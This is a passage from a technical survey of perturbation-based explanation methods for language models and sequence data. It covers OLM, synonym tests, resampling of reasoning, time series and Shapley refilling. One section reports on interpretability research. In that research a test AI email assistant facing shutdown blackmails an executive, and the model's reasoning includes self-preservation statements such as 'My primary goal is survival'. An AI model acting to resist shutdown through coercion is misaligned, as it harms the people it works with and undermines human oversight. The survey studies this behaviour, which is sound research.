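In one example, a model gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a positive probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which gives the comma a score of 2.5. Replacing the comma with the word "a" lowers the probability only to 0.977, which gives a score of 0.13.

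Averaging over the vocabulary takes 30,522 model calls per token. Kim and colleagues reduce this by skipping words to which BERT assigns a very low probability. A threshold of 0.00001 leaves 791 words on average, and the scores correlate at 0.9999 with the full calculation. A threshold of 0.001 leaves 33 words, with a correlation of 0.993. For a 20-token sentence, the higher threshold takes about 660 calls instead of 610,000, while leave-one-out deletion needs 20.

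The replacements should also suit the target model's subject. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. Extra training on the right kind of text seems to correct much of the fault seen in "good film, but very glum".

It is less certain that the resulting scores are more faithful. Kim and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. Their method scored 0.497, compared with 0.517 for an unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding. The difference is small, and the test replaced tokens using BERT, while their method measures the effect of those same replacements. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* warns that such results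 depend on how a test removes tokens. When Hase and colleagues compared replacement functions by accuracy, this kind of averaging did worst, although accuracy has its own problems as a measure.

### The same length and sometimes the same meaning

Both methods replace one token or word with another, so the other words stay in place and temporal predicates add almost nothing. ReX solves this with separate deletions and swaps, but these can turn the plausible sentences BERT generates back into fragments.

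A replacement can also restore the meaning it was supposed to remove. BERT put "good" back in 34 of 100 draws, and many of the others were words like "nice" and "great", probably because "but very glum" suggests that something favourable came before. Harbecke accepts this, arguing that a word adds little information if the context already implies it. This holds for a reader who can infer the missing word, but the target model may not be able to. If a model's output depends entirely on "good", and the context makes "good" almost certain, OLM will still give the word a score close to zero.

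The context can also mislead in grammar tests. Harbecke applied OLM to a model that judges whether sentences are grammatical. BERT tends to repair mistakes, so it changed "John paid me against the book" to "John paid me for the book". The average score per word was 0.275 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in grammatical ones, because BERT almost never broke a correct sentence. Deletion had the opposite bias. For this task, generally realistic text differs from the training data, which deliberately includes errors.

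Replacing a single word also leaves the rest of the sentence in place, which constrains the replacement. In "good film, but very glum", "good" and "but" already suggest that something unfavourable follows. Replacing two words together would loosen this constraint. Kim and colleagues give a formula for this, in which BERT fills one gap and then uses that word to help fill the other. However, 791 candidates for each gap make about 626,000 pairs, so a program would have to sample pairs rather than try them all.

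### Filling gaps with more or fewer words

A language model can also fill a gap without being told how many words are missing. T5, one of the target models in the ReX experiments, learned to do this in training, where a single marker stood for a run of missing tokens. This makes realistic changes of length possible:

| Text with a gap | Possible filling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| He ___ fails in any exam | nothing | A grammatical deletion of "never" |
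| He never ___ fails in any exam | "studies but rarely" | "fails" moves from one to four places after "never" |
| He never fails in any ___ | "of his difficult exams" | The sentence gets longer, but "never" and "fails" stay adjacent |

The second row is especially useful because deletion can't move two words apart and a swap usually garbles the sentence. ReX could use these samples without changing its predicates, since it tests them on the finished text. Each sample requires one extra call to a language model, which is slow if the target model is small but adds relatively little time if it is large.

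The added words also affect the output. "He never studies but rarely fails in any exam" changes the distance between "never" and "fails", but it also introduces "studies" and "rarely". A program should therefore try several fillings for each distance and average the outputs. Infilling also leaves the remaining words in their original order. To reverse two of them, a language model would have to rewrite the sentence, as in "He fails exams but never cheats", which changes even more of it.

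Harbecke suggested a more ambitious version, in which a network encodes all of a sentence's content except the removed word and then generates a new sentence from that encoding. However, the network may not detect that anything is missing. If a review loses its strong adjective, the network might generate a neutral statement, but a fair comparison needs another opinion in the adjective's place.

In *LIME-LLM* (2026), LIME still chooses which words to hide, but a large language model then writes one fluent sentence for each choice. One strategy uses neutral fillings that keep the label, and the other uses fillings meant to bring the text close to a change of label. The strategy affects what a weight means, because replacing "awful" with "wonderful" will usually change the output much more than replacing it with "long", even though both edits are realistic. Because each choice of hidden words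 gets only one sentence, the regression can separate the effect of losing a word from the effect of the particular filling only by averaging over many different choices.

### Synonyms and the spread of answers

Replacing a word with a near-synonym keeps almost everything about a prompt, including its meaning. This is the approach of Rauba and colleagues, whose reason for comparing many answers before and after an edit came up earlier. For each token, they find the nearest alternatives in an embedding space, put each one into the prompt and collect a set of answers. They convert the answers to embeddings and compute the energy distance between the two sets:

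$$E=2A-B-C,$$

where $A$ is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the edited one, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances within each set. Suppose answers to the same prompt differ by 0.2 on average. If answers to different prompts also differ by 0.2, then $E=0$ and the edit had no visible effect. If they differ by 0.3, then $E=0.2$. A significance test shows whether a value this large could be chance.

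The method works with any model that returns text. It keeps the order of the words and, apart from differences in tokenization, the length. But it needs many answers from the model. A 50-word prompt with three synonyms per word would need 6,040, if the model answers the original prompt and each edited version 40 times.

A synonym test measures a model's sensitivity to wording, not its dependence on information. If the model treats "fever" and "high temperature" the same way, the score for "fever" will be low, even if the diagnosis depends on the patient having a fever. A high score is therefore more often a warning that the model is too sensitive to wording than an explanation of its prediction. In a medical example from Rauba and colleagues, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which they take as a sign that the model is stable.

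Their other results are harder to interpret. They ranked the words of a prompt by importance for seven language models, and the correlations between the models' rankings ran from −0.07 to 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14. They read this as evidence that the models respond to different words. But if most of the importance scores are close to zero, their order is mostly noise, and the correlations would be low even for similar models. Running the method twice on the same model would show how much agreement to expect.

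### Regenerating the rest of a reasoning text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Deleting a sentence from that reasoning is a poor test of whether it led to the answer, because later sentences may still contain its conclusions. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that when an important step was removed or altered, the model could often recover the right answer from the other steps.

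Editing a step by hand has the same problem. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested an AI agent that had to decide whether to move a log file that might be locked. The experimenters replaced the words about the lock in the agent's reasoning with their opposites. In Qwen3-8B, this clearly weakened an internal signal for whether the file was locked. But the edit changed the agent's decision only once across two models and 72 pairs of tasks, apparently because the rest of the reasoning still contained the original conclusions and plans.

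Resampling avoids this by discarding everything after the step in question. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut the reasoning just before sentence $S_i$ and have the model continue 100 times. They keep the runs in which the new sentence $T_i$ means something different from $S_i$, and compare their final answers with those of 100 runs that continue after $S_i$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr].$$

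$A'$ is the answer without the sentence, $A$ is the answer with it, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much their distributions differ. The model generates every word of every sample, so the samples are as realistic as its ordinary output. They can vary in length and in the order of their later steps.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially works toward 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the leading 6 needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. Resampling shows that sentence 13, where the model decided to check by converting the number to decimal, redirected the reasoning toward the correct answer. An older method, which interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer, misses this effect because the model has only made a plan at that point and its immediate answers are still wrong.

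The same difference appeared across ten mathematics problems. Forcing an immediate answer made calculations look most important, while resampling made plans and moments of doubt look more important. The resampling result seems right, since a calculation often follows almost automatically from the plan before it.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared resampled sentences directly with artificial ones. In their test scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to pause. They wrote some by hand, copied some from other reasoning texts, and drew others from what the model itself might have written at that point. The table shows how often the inserted sentence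 had no effect on the next lines and how often it changed the plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

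In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. The difference was larger in the final decisions, where artificial sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail but some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated it. In mathematics, the model instead ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context.

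The blackmail result may also have less to do with realism than Macar and colleagues suppose. A typical handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one was "However, that's speculative", which responds to a specific idea in the sentence before it. Doubt about a particular plan is a better reason to drop it than doubt in general. Being likely was evidently not enough, because when they had an AI agent choose insertions with the help of the model's token probabilities, those insertions still had less effect than resampled ones.

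Resampling a sentence once doesn't always remove its content, because the model may write the same thing a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea no longer reappears, and count the rounds. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and the final decision was almost the same in runs without them. Plans took more rounds to remove, and runs without them ended differently.

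The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the one for plans. The method measures the effect of a sentence planning blackmail by keeping only runs in which no similar sentence appears later. Runs that end in blackmail usually contain such a sentence, so this selection favours runs that end another way. Part of the measured effect would therefore appear even if the original sentence had no influence.

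Resampling takes a lot of compute. The reasoning texts in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 runs per sentence, each regenerating half the text on average, one explanation takes about 30 million tokens. Resampling also requires a model that can continue from the middle of its own reasoning, which many commercial services don't allow. It measures a sentence's total effect, including everything the model later wrote because of it, so it can't show what would happen if a step moved while the others stayed the same, which is the kind of question we can answer with temporal predicates.

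### Time series and event records

For measurements, the simplest replacement is random noise around each value, which ReX uses for heart traces. Neighbouring readings in a real trace depend on each other, so independent noise makes a smooth curve jagged. *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models* (Meng, 2024) produces more realistic replacements by training a network to fill in randomly hidden intervals of real series, while a second network is trained to distinguish the generated values from real data. To explain a prediction, the method splits the series into segments, replaces different segments with generated values and searches for the smallest set of original segments that preserves the output. It then splits those segments further, down to single readings.

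Meng also connects unrealistic samples with unstable explanations. In one example, a classifier recognizes the letter "E" from hand movements recorded by a smartwatch. LIME highlighted different readings when it was run twice on the same recording. Meng instead fits LIME to neighbouring series from a generative model, with weights that adapt to their distances. Both methods treat the classifier as a black box, but they need enough suitable data to train a generator. The first method also keeps the series at its original length, so it can't show whether a classifier responds to the time between two heartbeats.

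Realistic deletion is harder for measurements than for text. In a heart trace, a program could remove a whole beat or shorten a flat stretch, so that the two ends still meet. Liu and Zhang say no good perturbation model is known for data such as stock prices. If the daily prices are 100, 104, 102 and 105, deleting the second price leaves 100, 102 and 105, which merges two daily moves into one. Deleting the second move, the fall of 2, leaves 100, 104 and 107, which keeps the other moves but changes the final price. Neither is clearly the right way to remove a day. A generator might learn what plausible prices look like, but it would have only one history per market to learn from.

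An advantage of event records is that people often know the rules they follow. Suppose a hospital record contains an admission, a blood test, its result, a drug and a discharge. These five events have 120 possible orders. Requiring the admission to come first and the discharge last leaves six, and also requiring the result to follow the test leaves three. A program can enforce such rules with the temporal logic or Declare templates described earlier, or it can discard the samples that break them.

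Each rule also removes evidence. If the hospital gives the drug only after the result, every realistic sample that contains both events has the result before the drug. No surrogate can then learn whether the model would react to the reverse order.

### Following the data or probing the model

Harbecke and Alt think samples should be realistic, and that this matters more than keeping them close to the original. Others, including Lu and Datta, accept unrealistic samples because such samples show how the model itself works. The two positions lead to different explanations when elements of a sequence tend to occur together.

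Suppose half of a hospital's records contain both a glucose test and insulin, and the other half contain neither. A model ignores the test and outputs 1 whenever a record contains insulin. To explain the output for a record with both events, a program can either delete an event or refill its place based on how events occur together in the real records. Since the two events always occur together, refilling one from the other always restores it. For Shapley values, the program can also refill each removed event at random with probability one half, its overall frequency, regardless of the other event.

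| Method | Insulin | Glucose test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one event | 1 | 0 |
| Replace one event from context, as in OLM | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, refilling events independently | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value, refilling events from context | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values in both rows add up to 0.5, the difference between the model's output of 1 and its average output of 0.5. When the program refills events from context, knowing either the test or the insulin is enough to predict the output, so each gets part of the 0.5. When it refills them independently, it also runs the model on records with a test but no insulin, and the outputs show that the model doesn't use the test.

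Independent refilling and deletion show what the model uses. Someone checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature needs to know this, as does a hospital that is about to start recording tests without insulin. It would be wrong to tell either of them that the test gets a quarter of the credit, and worse to give them OLM's result, that insulin doesn't matter.

Refilling from context shows what each event reveals about the output among records like these. This can be the better thing to know when the model will only ever see such records. A second training run might produce a model that relies on the test and ignores insulin. The two models would agree on every real record, and methods that follow the data would explain them identically. Deletion would give opposite explanations because of a difference that arose by chance in training and never affects a patient. Hase and colleagues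 raised this concern about unfamiliar inputs.

Requiring every edited sequence to be realistic is too restrictive for explanations of order, because it can rule out the swaps that would show whether the model uses order at all. To limit the errors that unrealistic samples cause, a user can fit the surrogate twice, once to freely edited samples and once to realistic ones, and compare the results. In the hospital example, the glucose test would get a Shapley value of 0 with freely edited samples and 0.25 with realistic ones, which suggests that its credit comes from patterns in the records and not from the model. If an order predicate has a large weight only on scrambled samples, the model may be reacting to the scrambling. The user can check this by writing a few natural sequences in both orders and running the model on them.
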